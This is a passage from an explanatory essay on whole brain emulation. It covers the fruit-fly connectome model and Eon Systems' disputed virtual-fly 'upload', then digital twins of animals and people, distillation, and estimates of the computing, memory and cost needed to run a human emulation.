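Two of the model's errors suggest what it is missing. One cell type, Phantom, makes live flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that it works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which would have no effect in the model because that neuron is already silent there. The model also failed to predict that Usnea, another type of neuron, matters for feeding. When the researchers blocked a gene that Usnea neurons need to make neuropeptides, the flies fed less readily, as they do when Usnea is silenced. This suggests that Usnea acts partly through neuropeptides,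 which the model leaves out.

Changing the synaptic strength of 0.275 mV by 30% in either direction made little difference, and accuracy stayed between 85% and 88%. Wrongly treating glutamate, a common transmitter, as excitatory did much more damage. Bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false positive rate in the 106-type test rose from 1% to 16%.

### A fly in a simulated body

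In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, paused to clean itself and then ate. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, wrote that the video showed a copy of a biological brain making a body move, and was "not an animation". Michael Andregg, the chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal", according to The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026).

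Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it worked. The company connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The software repeated the same loop every 15 milliseconds of simulated time:

- Events in the virtual world activated sensory neurons. Sugar activated taste neurons, for example, and dust activated touch neurons in the antennae.
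- The brain model calculated how this activity spread.
- The software read a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and converted their activity into simple instructions. Two of these neurons controlled steering, another controlled forward speed, and others started grooming or feeding.
- Separate controllers moved the joints, which changed what the fly sensed next.

The controllers had learned to imitate the movements of real flies, so they could make the body walk without the brain model. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into coordinated steps. Eon simulated none of them. It also used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which link the brain to the nerve cord, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affected the body. A separate model of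 the fly's visual system fed activity into the brain model, but the company describes this as "decorative" because it had little effect on the simulated fly's behaviour.

The wiring therefore determined, at most, which behaviour occurred and when. The links from sugar to feeding and from touch to grooming came from the connectome, but Shiu and colleagues had already found both in the model without a body.

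Even this contribution is hard to see in the video. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a Substack essay, points out that a short script could produce much the same behaviour by telling the fly to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar and otherwise walk forward. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, goes further and argues that such a body could make even random signals look like fly behaviour. The foundation wants developers to compare a model's internal activity with that of a living fly. Eon could also have shuffled the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, and checked whether the fly still behaved normally, but its account reports no such test.

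In The Verge, other neuroscientists criticised the claim. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing a whole fly brain, and that the model lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. The second criticism is only partly right, because the model uses predicted transmitters and substitutes synapse counts for measured strengths. Alexander Bates of Harvard Medical School said that Eon should test the virtual fly against real data with clearly defined measures. Andregg had cited "91% behavior accuracy", but neither the reporter nor Bates could find an explanation of it. The figure matches the 91% from the 2024 paper, which tested the brain model before it had a body.

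Some of Eon's advisers had doubts. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had advised the company not to claim it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted the comment.

Andregg stood by his claim, but told The Verge that there are different levels of uploading and that the fly was not a perfect replica. Eon is more cautious in its technical account, where it warns readers not to treat the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. The walking is a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, because nothing in the controllers corresponds to the fly's nerve cord. The brain model could more reasonably be called an emulation, though a very crude one, because it copies the connections that produce the response.

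### The complete nervous system

Later in 2026, the Janelia Research Campus and Google Research released MaleCNS, a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons. The map includes the nerve cord, so modellers can now try to replace trained controllers like Eon's with a fly's own wiring.

The first public demonstrations have not convincingly done this. Programmers used the map to play video games such as Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the projects whose source he could locate did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber project's creator said it was overtrained on a single track, did not work on others and made little use of what the fly saw.

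*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobby project, comes closer. It runs the whole map with Shiu and colleagues' settings, slightly faster than real time on one graphics card. A webcam provides the simulated fly's vision. Its leg motor neurons set the speed of a small walking machine, and the machine's motion sensors feed back into the fly's sense of balance. Signals pass through the nerve cord here, but the machine's mechanical linkages still produce the steps. A stronger test would be to connect each motor neuron to the matching muscle in a simulated body with no built-in gait and see whether the fly could walk.

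### A network the size of a human brain

In 2024 researchers ran a network of 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. Each second of simulated activity took about two minutes to run, so a day would have taken about four months.

This simulation could not have copied a person's brain, because no synapse-level map of a human brain exists. Zanichelli and colleagues describe runs on this scale as feasibility studies. They show that computers can update that many neurons and pass signals between them, but not that the network can remember or reason. The fly model is over 600,000 times smaller, but it is better evidence for emulation because its wiring came from an animal and researchers checked its predictions in living flies.

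For animals between the fly and the human, models cover only parts of the brain. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists had modelled regions of the mouse brain, including a column of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex, about 0.3% of a mouse's neurons.

### Translation from milliseconds to weeks

Translation, the step that turns a static map into a running model, has to reproduce processes that work at very different speeds.

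| Timescale | What the model must reproduce | How well researchers understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | How neurons respond to input | The basic equations are well established, but the necessary level of detail is not |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Temporary strengthening or weakening of synapses with repeated use | Fairly well, with good models of some synapses |
| Minutes to hours | Lasting changes in synaptic strength | Models fit laboratory experiments, but may not hold in natural conditions |
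| Days to weeks | Growth and loss of synapses | Least well |

The fly model covers only the first row. It is a frozen-weights model, meaning that the connection strengths (w in the equations above) never change. Its voltages and inputs do change, but without further stimulation they return almost completely to rest within about a tenth of a second. Activity can last longer if it circulates through loops of neurons, but once it dies away, the model is exactly as it was before. The model therefore can't learn to associate a smell with sugar, however often the two are paired.

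A frozen model of a person would have a similar problem. If the scan and the fast rules were good enough, it might recall old memories and behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form lasting memories of anything after the scan. Its owner could restart it for each short task, but it would never get better at the work.

### Why the rules of learning are hard to measure

To model plasticity, researchers need to know how each type of synapse changes after a given pattern of activity, and how long the change takes. Since scanning destroys the brain, they cannot compare the same synapse before and after learning. Comparing trained animals with untrained ones only partly solves this problem, because their wiring would have differed even without training.

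Researchers can keep brain cells or slices of brain alive in a dish and measure their synapses repeatedly. They stimulate the neurons in a fixed pattern and fit rules to the results. But nobody knows whether these rules also describe synapses in the brain of an animal that moves, sleeps and wakes.

Besides spikes, lasting changes depend on enzymes, gene activity and newly made proteins, which hormones, stress, sleep and drugs can all affect. A rule based only on spike timing cannot represent these influences.

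Researchers could try to collect the missing data by growing many kinds of neuron, stimulating them in different ways, and preserving them at set times to read their chemistry. The neurons would take months to mature, and nobody knows how many combinations of cell type and activity would need testing. Simulating the molecules in a synapse might avoid some of this work, but would currently cost far more per measurement. Brain scans of living people average over thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules could produce the same average, so scans can't replace these experiments.

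On the other hand, people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules that change it. If so, researchers would need to work out most of the rules only once, and could use them for many people with modest adjustments.

### If the rules are slightly wrong

Some people argue that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would still be a coherent person, but a changed one. People still function, and remain recognisable, when something affects their mechanisms of learning. Certain antidepressants alter how people process emotions, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) make it harder to form memories, and lack of sleep weakens new memories. An emulation with imperfect rules might likewise have a somewhat different temperament, or learn less well.

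This evidence supports the argument less than it first appears to. When a drug alters part of a working brain, the rest can often compensate, but in an emulation the mechanisms that should compensate might also be wrong. For example, if a synapse strengthens whenever the neurons on both sides of it fire together, they become more likely to fire together again, which strengthens the synapse further. Real brains have other processes that keep this growth in check. If a model had the balance slightly wrong, the error could build up until much of the network fell silent or fired uncontrollably, as in a seizure.

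The examples are also selective, because doctors do not prescribe drugs that leave patients incoherent. Faults in the same molecular machinery can cause epilepsy and severe intellectual disability. The fact that people can often think and speak after losing a large amount of brain tissue adds little support, because it shows that the brain's fast responses are robust, whereas mistakes in plasticity accumulate over time.

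The argument is more convincing for short runs. After an hour, most synapses in an emulation would still be close to their scanned strengths, so its character would probably survive small errors. After a year of learning by the wrong rules, there is much less reason to expect this. A gradual change could also be more dangerous than a breakdown, because an owner would notice if an emulation stopped working but might not notice if its loyalties shifted.

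Researchers could help settle the matter by giving a fly model learning rules that work, introducing errors of known sizes, and testing whether it still behaves like a fly after days of simulated experience.

### From flies to people

The fly model gives supporters of human emulation some encouragement. Using only synapse counts, predicted transmitters and identical simple neurons, it correctly predicted many effects in circuits for feeding and grooming. It did not need recordings from every neuron, which would not be available for a human.

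But feeding and grooming involve a small part of the brain. Even with the strongest taste of sugar, only 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons (less than 0.4%) became active. These behaviours are also largely innate. Shiu and colleagues used a map of one fly and tested its predictions on others, so the successful predictions must depend on features that flies share. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, their result is progress towards a species-generic emulation. The result does not show that a model can preserve what one animal has learned, and an emulation of an engineer or a lawyer would be of little use without that person's training.

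Some of the fly model's rules would be wrong for a human brain. For example, the model treats glutamate as inhibitory, but it is the main excitatory transmitter in mammals. Researchers would therefore have to work out many of the rules again in mice or other mammals. Checking a human model would also be much harder, because researchers cannot breed people, as they can flies, to have neurons that respond to light.

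Wissner-Gross wrote that after the fly, emulating a mouse becomes a question "of scale, not of kind". That may be true of the computing, but learning is a different kind of problem, and neither the 2024 model nor Eon's virtual fly included it. A better test would be to train a fly to avoid a smell, map its brain, and see whether a model built from the map also avoided the smell.

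## Experiments with low-fidelity models

Shiu and colleagues built their fly model from a complete scan but left out most of the biology. Engineers could simplify a human emulation in the same way. They might use simpler neurons, drop the weakest synapses or freeze the connections, checking after each cut that the model still behaved like the original. This would make the emulation cheaper to run and leave them less biology to translate correctly, but they would still have to scan the brain first.

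The alternative is to skip most or all of the brain scan. Researchers record an animal's brain activity or behaviour, then train an artificial neural network by gradually adjusting its connection strengths until its output matches the recordings. Those connections need not correspond to real synapses, so the network can match the recordings without resembling the brain's internal structure. It is therefore hard to know how much of the original brain such a model has captured.

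### Filming a mouse's whole life

"Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads", the $10 million proposal from the 2023 Oxfordshire workshop, takes the second route. It would fit a network to recordings of a mouse's whole life. The network would control a virtual copy of the mouse's body in virtual surroundings, and training would continue until the network did what the real mouse did. Building known anatomy into the network's layout would leave fewer possibilities for training to search. The mouse would be about two years old when the researchers compared it with the network on new tasks and scanned its brain.

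A rough calculation shows how much the training depends on anatomy. A mouse has about 170 billion synapses and lives for about two years, or 63 million seconds. To determine the strength of every synapse, the recordings would have to supply about 2,700 independent numbers per second throughout its life. Perhaps a hundred joint angles are enough to describe a mouse's posture, and most of them can be predicted from their values a moment earlier. The rest of the information would have to come from whatever all mouse brains have in common.

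The budget also looks too small for the brain scan. Even Schons's optimistic estimate for a mouse connectome is $100 million, ten times the cost of the entire project. According to Foresight Institute's *Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads* (2023), a summary of the group's presentation, the group considered scanning only selected parts at high resolution. That would be cheaper but would leave much of the network unchecked.

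If the method worked, it might become easier to repeat. With a trained network and a brain scan for enough mice, researchers could train a second network to predict each mouse's network settings from its scan. They could then model a new mouse from its scan and any recordings they had.

There is no sign that anyone has carried out the project. It came sixth of eight in the workshop's vote, and Foresight Institute funded only the top three, with grants of $1,000 to $3,000.

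The closest effort since then comes from Catalin Mitelut, a neuroscientist who was not on the workshop's list of participants. In *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, a talk for Foresight Institute, he described recording rodents' natural behaviour for weeks at a time to build models of it. He has since founded Netholabs, a British start-up that, according to the directory PL Network, wants to develop the first digital twins of rodents. It also hopes to find scaling laws for emulation, meaning rules for how much a model improves with more data or computing.

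*Mus siliconus* (2026), a position paper, proposes a different sort of virtual mouse, with realistic bones, muscles and touch but a very simple nervous system. The nervous system would be based on the Bonhoeffer–van der Pol equations, which describe a nerve cell's activity with two variables. Such a model could help explain how mice move, but it would have nowhere to store what a particular mouse had learned.

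### What existing models predict

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular thing, fitted to data from it. Researchers have built several that model parts of brains or coarse measurements of whole brains. Others have trained language models to predict what people will say or choose.

| Model | Training data | What it predicts | Time span | Whom it copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex | Over 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice | Neurons' responses to videos | Moment by moment, while a video plays | Individual mice |
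| Larval zebrafish brain | Two hours of recordings from one fish | Activity of over 70,000 neurons | The next 30 seconds | One fish |
| Resting human brains | Brain scans of 6,986 people | Patterns of activity in 90 regions | The length of a scan | Each person |
| Centaur, a language model | Over 10 million choices by 60,000 people | The next choice in a psychology experiment | One experiment | People in general |
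| Interview-based agents | Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people | Answers to surveys and choices in games | Around the time of the interview | Each person |

None of these models has had to predict how an individual would change over months.

### Digital twins of animals

The mouse model is the most impressive of the animal twins. Stanford Medicine (2025) reported that Andreas Tolias and colleagues recorded neurons in the visual cortex while mice watched films. They trained a network on the recordings, and The Debrief's *The "Holy Grail" of Neuroscience?* describes its four parts. One part works out what reaches the mouse's eyes, and another allows for its behaviour, such as running. The core extracts visual features from the video, and the readout predicts each neuron's response from those features.

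The models of all the mice share the same core. To model a new mouse, the researchers keep the core and fit the remaining parts to a small amount of data from that animal. The twin can then predict responses to new videos, and even to kinds of images absent from its training, such as visual noise.

Anatomists had mapped a cubic millimetre of visual cortex in one of the team's mice, so the team could also compare the model with the brain's structure. The model predicted the neurons' anatomical types, some features of their branches, and which of them connected to one another, using only their responses. It also helped the researchers find that neurons are more likely to connect with others that respond to the same feature than with those that respond to the same part of the visual field. This comparison is a small version of the connectome check in "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads", and it suggests that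 a network can learn something about a brain's structure from the brain's activity.

The twin is still far from a copy of a mouse. It models only vision and does not choose actions or form memories. Most of the information in it comes from the core, which describes mice in general.

The zebrafish models cover almost a whole brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann et al., 2025) recorded the neurons of a larval zebrafish while showing it moving patterns and other visual stimuli. Anatomists are now mapping the same fish's wiring. Given a stretch of recent activity, a model must predict every neuron's activity over the next 30 seconds. The first models beat simple guesses, such as assuming that each neuron stays at its average, but left plenty of room for improvement.

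Once anatomists finish mapping the wiring, researchers will be able to give the map to one forecasting model, withhold it from another, and measure how much it improves the forecasts. This would be one of the most informative tests of the value of anatomical constraints.

### Digital twins of people

Human digital twins use much coarser data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood flow and oxygen, which occur seconds after the neural activity, and it averages over about 70,000 neurons in each cubic millimetre.

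The largest set of personal models so far appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*, Rubén Herzog and colleagues divided each person's brain into 90 regions and gave each region one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. They adjusted the populations until the model produced an fMRI signal similar to the person's own. In 2,018 people, the personal models fitted the scans 12% better on average than group models did, and the fit improved for all but 19 of them.

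The researchers also checked the models against data they had not used for fitting. A region's grey matter volume correlated with the model's estimate of how excitable that region was, but the average correlation was 0.266, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The personal models therefore contain some information about individuals, but not much, and the researchers did not test whether the models could forecast anything.

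A much more intensive project began in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years. It will use a powerful fMRI scanner and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of active groups of neurons and is much faster than fMRI. The researchers will train an AI model on the data. Private donors are paying for the project, but Stanford has not said how much. It is unclear whether the model will be feasible or useful.

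The plan works out at 140 hours per person, which is a lot for brain imaging. If all of it were fMRI, with a complete image every second at a resolution of one millimetre, it would give around 600 billion numbers per person, or one for every 280 synapses. Many of those numbers would also be nearly the same as their neighbours. Such data might show how a person's broad patterns of brain activity differ from the average, but they could not determine the brain's wiring.

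Some people hope that coarse brain data will be enough. The LessWrong forum post *Shouldn't we just superimitate low-res uploads?* asks whether training a network to predict the next MEG reading might be about as useful as a full emulation, and far easier. A reply suggests adjusting language models to fit fMRI data. Neither idea has yet produced a recognisable copy of a person.

Ruohan Zhang and colleagues at the University of Warwick propose combining several kinds of measurement. As The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* explains, electron microscopes would supply fine detail from small samples, statistical maps would estimate the types of cell and connection elsewhere, and MRI would supply the individual's large-scale anatomy. Zhang reserves the term "digital twin" for a model that represents a specific person and keeps receiving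 new data from them. This approach is a weak way to copy someone because the fine wiring would come from other people. If memories depend on fine wiring, as most neuroscientists think, the model would lack the person's memories.

### Language models of individuals

Language models can be trained to predict people's behaviour without modelling the brain. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama trained further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. Given an experiment's instructions and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. For participants who were not in its training data, it predicted choices better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment. But Centaur mostly learned what people do in general, and its only information about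 an individual is what they have already done in the same experiment.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) used more personal data. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and views, for about two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer a large social survey as that person would.

People do not answer the same survey identically twice, so the researchers asked the participants to take it again two weeks later. Participants matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, and the model matched them about 69% of the time:

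69% ÷ 81% ≈ 0.85

The model was therefore 85% as accurate as the people themselves. This is a sensible way to score a copy, and it resembles Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that an emulation's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that met their standard would score about 1.

When the model received only basic facts such as age, sex and politics, it scored 0.71. Two hours of conversation therefore added 14 percentage points. Much of a person's survey behaviour can be predicted from a few basic facts, so a high survey score is weak evidence that a model has copied that person.

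### Distillation

Distillation is a way to make a large model cheaper. A detailed model, the teacher, responds to many inputs, and a smaller network, the student, learns to give the same responses. If T(I) is the teacher's output for an input I, and S(I, θ) is the student's output when its connection strengths are θ, training searches for the θ that minimises the average of

|T(I) − S(I, θ)|²

over the training inputs. AI companies make cheaper versions of their language models in much the same way.

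Training a network on recordings of a living mouse is a kind of distillation, with the mouse as the teacher. An emulation would be a far better teacher, because its owner could read the activity of every neuron, return the emulation to an earlier state and try a different input, or run many copies at once. If the student network could learn from the activity inside each brain region, every second of emulation would supply billions of numbers. If it could learn only from what the emulation said and did, it would get much less information and need far more training.

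Engineers could also distil one region at a time, replacing its detailed model with a network that needs less compute and checking that the rest of the brain still behaved as before. If it did not, they would know which replacement had caused the problem.

Copying a few seconds of behaviour should be much easier than copying months of learning. Suppose training takes 1,000 examples. If each lasts ten seconds, the teacher has to run for less than three hours. If each covers six months, the total is 500 years. Separate copies could work through the examples in parallel, but the total computation would be the same, and even if each copy ran at five times human speed, the first results would take over a month.

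Short examples also contain little information about learning. Most synapses barely change in ten seconds, so a student that cannot learn may still match the teacher almost perfectly. The two diverge only later, once learning has changed the teacher. Errors are harder to control in long runs too. Training can start the student from the right state for each ten-second example, but over six months the student has to continue from its own earlier states, including any errors in them.

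A student with frozen connections could keep notes and reread them, as language models read records of earlier conversations. It might then know what had happened last week, like a person with amnesia who keeps a diary.

Distillation needs a detailed emulation to learn from, so it cannot make the first one arrive sooner. It could greatly reduce the computing power that later ones need, particularly for short jobs that begin from the same state each time. It would also require an emulated person to live through the training, perhaps for many subjective years, which raises a moral problem.

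### Whether a fitted model is ordinary AI

Language models already learn from human behaviour as recorded in text. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons calls them brain simulators "in a sense". A network trained on recordings of a person is closer to a language model than to an emulation, because it may give the same answers as the person for different reasons. If so, its developers have no more reason to trust its values than those of any other AI trained on human data.

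Similar behaviour can arise without copying. Digital Watch's *New AI brain model mirrors lab animal behaviour without using animal data* describes a model that researchers built from general biological principles. It learned to sort images into categories with the same accuracy and variability as laboratory animals, and reproduced some of their brain rhythms, without receiving any data from them. Matching an animal on one task is therefore almost no evidence that a model has copied that animal.

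Fitted models may also fail when circumstances change. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, an online essay, argues that researchers need to understand what the parts of the brain are for. Its author wonders, for example, why some neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex have receptors for the hormone oxytocin. One likely reason is that oxytocin helps mothers respond to their pups' cries. A network trained on recordings from a mouse that had never given birth would probably miss this effect, however well it fitted them.

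Supporters of low-fidelity emulation can reply that anatomy and individual data rule out most of the wrong explanations. Some evidence supports this. Ila Fiete of MIT's McGovern Institute sees promise in studies that combine training with known wiring to work out what individual neurons do. In one of them, researchers gave a network the wiring of part of a fly's visual system and trained it only to detect motion. Its neurons responded much like the corresponding neurons in real flies, although the network had not learned from recordings of them.

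Knowing the wiring does not always help so much. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied artificial networks, where they could check their results against a known answer. They gave a student network the same connections as its teacher but left it to learn the properties of each neuron. The student often reproduced the teacher's output while its neurons behaved quite differently. When the researchers also trained it on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the student's other neurons began to behave like the teacher's too.

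This result supports the reply, but only for a model that has both the wiring and some recordings of single neurons. Researchers can get both from a fly, a fish or a piece of mouse cortex, but hardly any of either from a living person. A human model built with current methods would be constrained by coarse scans and average anatomy, and would learn most of its behaviour from words. On the evidence so far, such a model is ordinary AI with some extra information about one person. That information could be useful, but it gives no special reason to think the model shares that person's values.

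### Telling a copy from an imitation

Mitelut proposes a kind of Turing test for low-fidelity emulations, in which a model passes if its natural behaviour is accurate enough to be mistaken for the animal's. This would be a useful minimum standard, but a good model of an average mouse might meet it, so other tests would be needed to check whether a model reproduces a particular mouse.

The simplest experiment is to fit a model to each of twenty mice, give all the mice a new task, and see whether each model predicts its own mouse better than it predicts the other nineteen. Inbred laboratory mice are almost genetically identical, so a model that passed would have captured something about its mouse's development or experience.

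A harder test would be to predict a memory that the recordings don't show. Before any recording begins, researchers could teach half of the mice to fear a certain sound, then not play it again until the final test. A network trained only on film would have little chance of identifying which mice were afraid. A network that also used a mouse's own wiring might identify them, if the wiring preserved the memory and the model could decode it. The researchers should then repeat the test with the wiring of a different mouse. If the predictions stayed the same, the model was not using anything specific to the individual mouse's wiring.

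Researchers could also intervene in ways the training data did not cover, such as giving the mouse a hormone or silencing a group of neurons, and make the equivalent change in the model. If the model works for the same reasons as the mouse's brain, it should change in the same way. To test learning, they could let the mouse and the model practise a new skill separately for several weeks, without correcting the model, and compare their progress and mistakes.

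A model of a person that uses brain data needs to be compared with an ordinary language model given the same diaries and interviews. Both would predict the person's choices in situations the person had never discussed, some with real money at stake. Researchers would score the predictions relative to how consistently the person makes the same choices when asked again, as Park and colleagues did. If the brain data did not improve the predictions, there would be little reason to call the model an emulation. If it did, researchers would still need to test the models' own decisions separately, because a model can predict that someone would keep a promise and then break one itself.

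Some of this work could start cheaply with artificial networks. A group at the 2023 workshop suggested deleting information from a network whose connections are fully known, then measuring how much of its function a reconstruction could recover. The group estimated that this would take six months and cost about $50,000, according to Foresight Institute.

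## Calculations of running cost

A human emulation that passed such tests would still have to be affordable to run. Engineers measure computing speed in operations per second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. Nobody knows how many operations per second a human emulation would need, mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail it must include.

### Counting operations

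AI Impacts (2015), a project that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, found published estimates of the brain's computing needs ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second. The range is so wide partly because the estimates count different things. The last column of the table below shows how many Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would be needed if each performs 67 trillion operations per second.

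| What the estimate counts | Operations per second | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, by average activity (2008, level 3) | 10¹⁵ | 15 |
| Simple spiking neurons (2008, level 4) | 10¹⁸ | 15,000 |
| Neurons in thousands of compartments (2008, level 5) | 10²² | 150 million |
| The same, with chemical concentrations (2008, level 6) | 10²⁵ | 150 billion |
| States and positions of protein complexes (2008, level 9) | 10³⁰ | 15 million billion |
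| Neurons in five compartments (2025) | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 209,000 |
| Doing the brain's useful work by any method (2020) | 10¹⁵ | 15 |

The 2008 figures come from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Even within levels 4 to 6, the range their workshop favoured, the estimates of required computing power differ by up to a factor of ten million.

The 2025 figure comes from the data behind the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. It is much lower than the 2008 figure for level 5 because they divided each neuron into five compartments, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom assumed about 10,000. The 2025 model has frozen weights, although its synapses weaken temporarily when heavily used. It also leaves out glia and the chemical signals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once.

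The last row is the central estimate from a 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. That software would not have to work like a brain, so his figure is closer to an estimate for human-level AI than for an emulation. It would apply to an emulation only if engineers could reduce a detailed model to a much simpler one, for example by distillation.

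### A detailed emulation on existing chips

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 online memo, works out what the five-compartment model would cost to run. Its author prepared the hardware estimates with the help of Claude, an AI model, and calls them rough, but the main steps are easy to check:

Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 80,000 operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹

Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 million operations per second ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷

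The 80,000 comes from about eight operations per synapse at each of 10,000 time steps per second. Synapses account for 98% of the work. Dividing the total by the speed of one chip gives:

1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (67 × 10¹²) ≈ 209,000 H100s

An H100 can perform far more than 67 trillion operations per second when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers, as it does for a language model. Brain wiring is too sparse and irregular for an emulation to make good use of the circuits that do this. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a human emulation as within the capabilities of Colossus, a cluster that xAI built with 100,000 H100s. Colossus could run seven emulations at its theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, but only half of one at 67 trillion operations per second per chip.

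Moving data is an even bigger problem than arithmetic. If the program updates every synapse at every step and each synapse takes up 16 bytes, the chips must read 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, so the emulation would need about nine million of them.

Most of those updates are unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times per second. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, using about 100 operations to calculate how the synapse has changed since the previous spike. If neurons fire once per second on average, this reduces the work for synapses 800-fold. The program still has to update the neurons at every step, and passing spikes between chips takes time, so the memo estimates that the whole simulation would speed up only 10- to 50-fold. With long-term plasticity added and some calculations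 done at lower precision, about 5,000 H100s could then do the arithmetic.

These savings are uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect event-driven methods to help greatly, but warn that the benefit shrinks in dense networks where many neurons fire at once. Most simulation software for graphics chips does not yet support these methods.

### Why memory may bind first

An event-driven program still has to store every synapse, including the inactive ones. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, where a petabyte is a million gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so at the upper end:

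3,000,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip = 37,500 chips

A model that learns would need more memory, because the program has to store a record of each synapse's recent activity. The memo estimates about 5 petabytes, or 3.5 if the program stores some values less precisely. Yet its central estimate is 20,000 chips, which hold only 1.6 petabytes. Even a bare list of the connections would take about 2 petabytes, at the memo's estimate of 100 bits per synapse. Engineers would have to compress the model further to fit it on the chips, mainly by deleting its weakest synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after this.

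The memo assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, so 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. An emulation that kept every synapse would need about 40,000 chips and cost $80,000 an hour. If engineers could delete most of the synapses, the cost might fall to $20,000 an hour.

El Capitan, a supercomputer owned by the US government, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and can perform 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. On paper, it could run the event-driven model now if someone had the data to put into it. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a leading supercomputer. Spread over five years, that is about $14,000 an hour before electricity and staff, so the memo's range looks reasonable.

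Asimov Press also gives a figure of 20,000 graphics chips for a human brain, but it assumes the simplest possible neurons, so it only weakly supports the memo's figure. According to the same essay, the chips would spend most of their time moving data.

Actual performance has been much worse than the estimates above. The 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons ran 120 times slower than a brain, even though it had only about 600 synapses per neuron and the estimates assume about 2,000. At $2 per chip-hour, its 14,000 chips would have cost about $3.4 million for each hour of simulated brain activity. Better software should close some of this gap, since neuroscientists have only recently begun to use large clusters of these chips.

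### A low-fidelity emulation

Suppose a low-fidelity emulation needed only Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second. Simple arithmetic gives:

10¹⁵ ÷ (67 × 10¹²) ≈ 15 chips, or $30 an hour

But if the model still stored one byte for each synapse, it would need far more chips to hold them:

170 × 10¹² bytes ÷ (80 × 10⁹ bytes per chip) ≈ 2,100 chips, or about $4,250 an hour

The emulation needs 14,000 times less arithmetic than the original detailed model, but its price is only about nine times lower than the memo's $40,000. A cheap emulation must therefore store less detail as well as do less arithmetic.

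At one byte per synapse, the model could not store the brain's wiring as a list of connections, because identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes. It would need a regular layout, as artificial neural networks have, in which each number's position shows which neurons it connects. To fit on 15 chips, the model could keep only one byte for every 140 synapses.

Whether a person could survive so much compression depends on how much synaptic detail matters. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from memory experiments, that people retain about two bits per second, or roughly 1.5 billion bits (less than 200 megabytes) over a lifetime. His estimate gives some hope for low-fidelity emulation, but it covers only what people can show they remember in a test. It leaves out most of what makes someone useful at work, including skills, judgement and the ability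 to see and speak.

### Limits on speed

Running an emulation faster could reduce the cost per hour of work. Memory determines the number of chips, so an emulation at five times human speed would still cost $40,000 an hour but would do five hours of work in that time, at $8,000 each.

The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and the chips have to exchange spikes as it runs. At N times human speed, the chips have 100/N microseconds to complete each step. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them.

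| Speed relative to a human | Time available per step | Result with 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds | 89 left for synapses and communication |
| 5× | 20 microseconds | 9 left |
| 10× | 10 microseconds | Too little time to update the neurons |
| 100× | 1 microsecond | About the time a message takes to cross the network and return |

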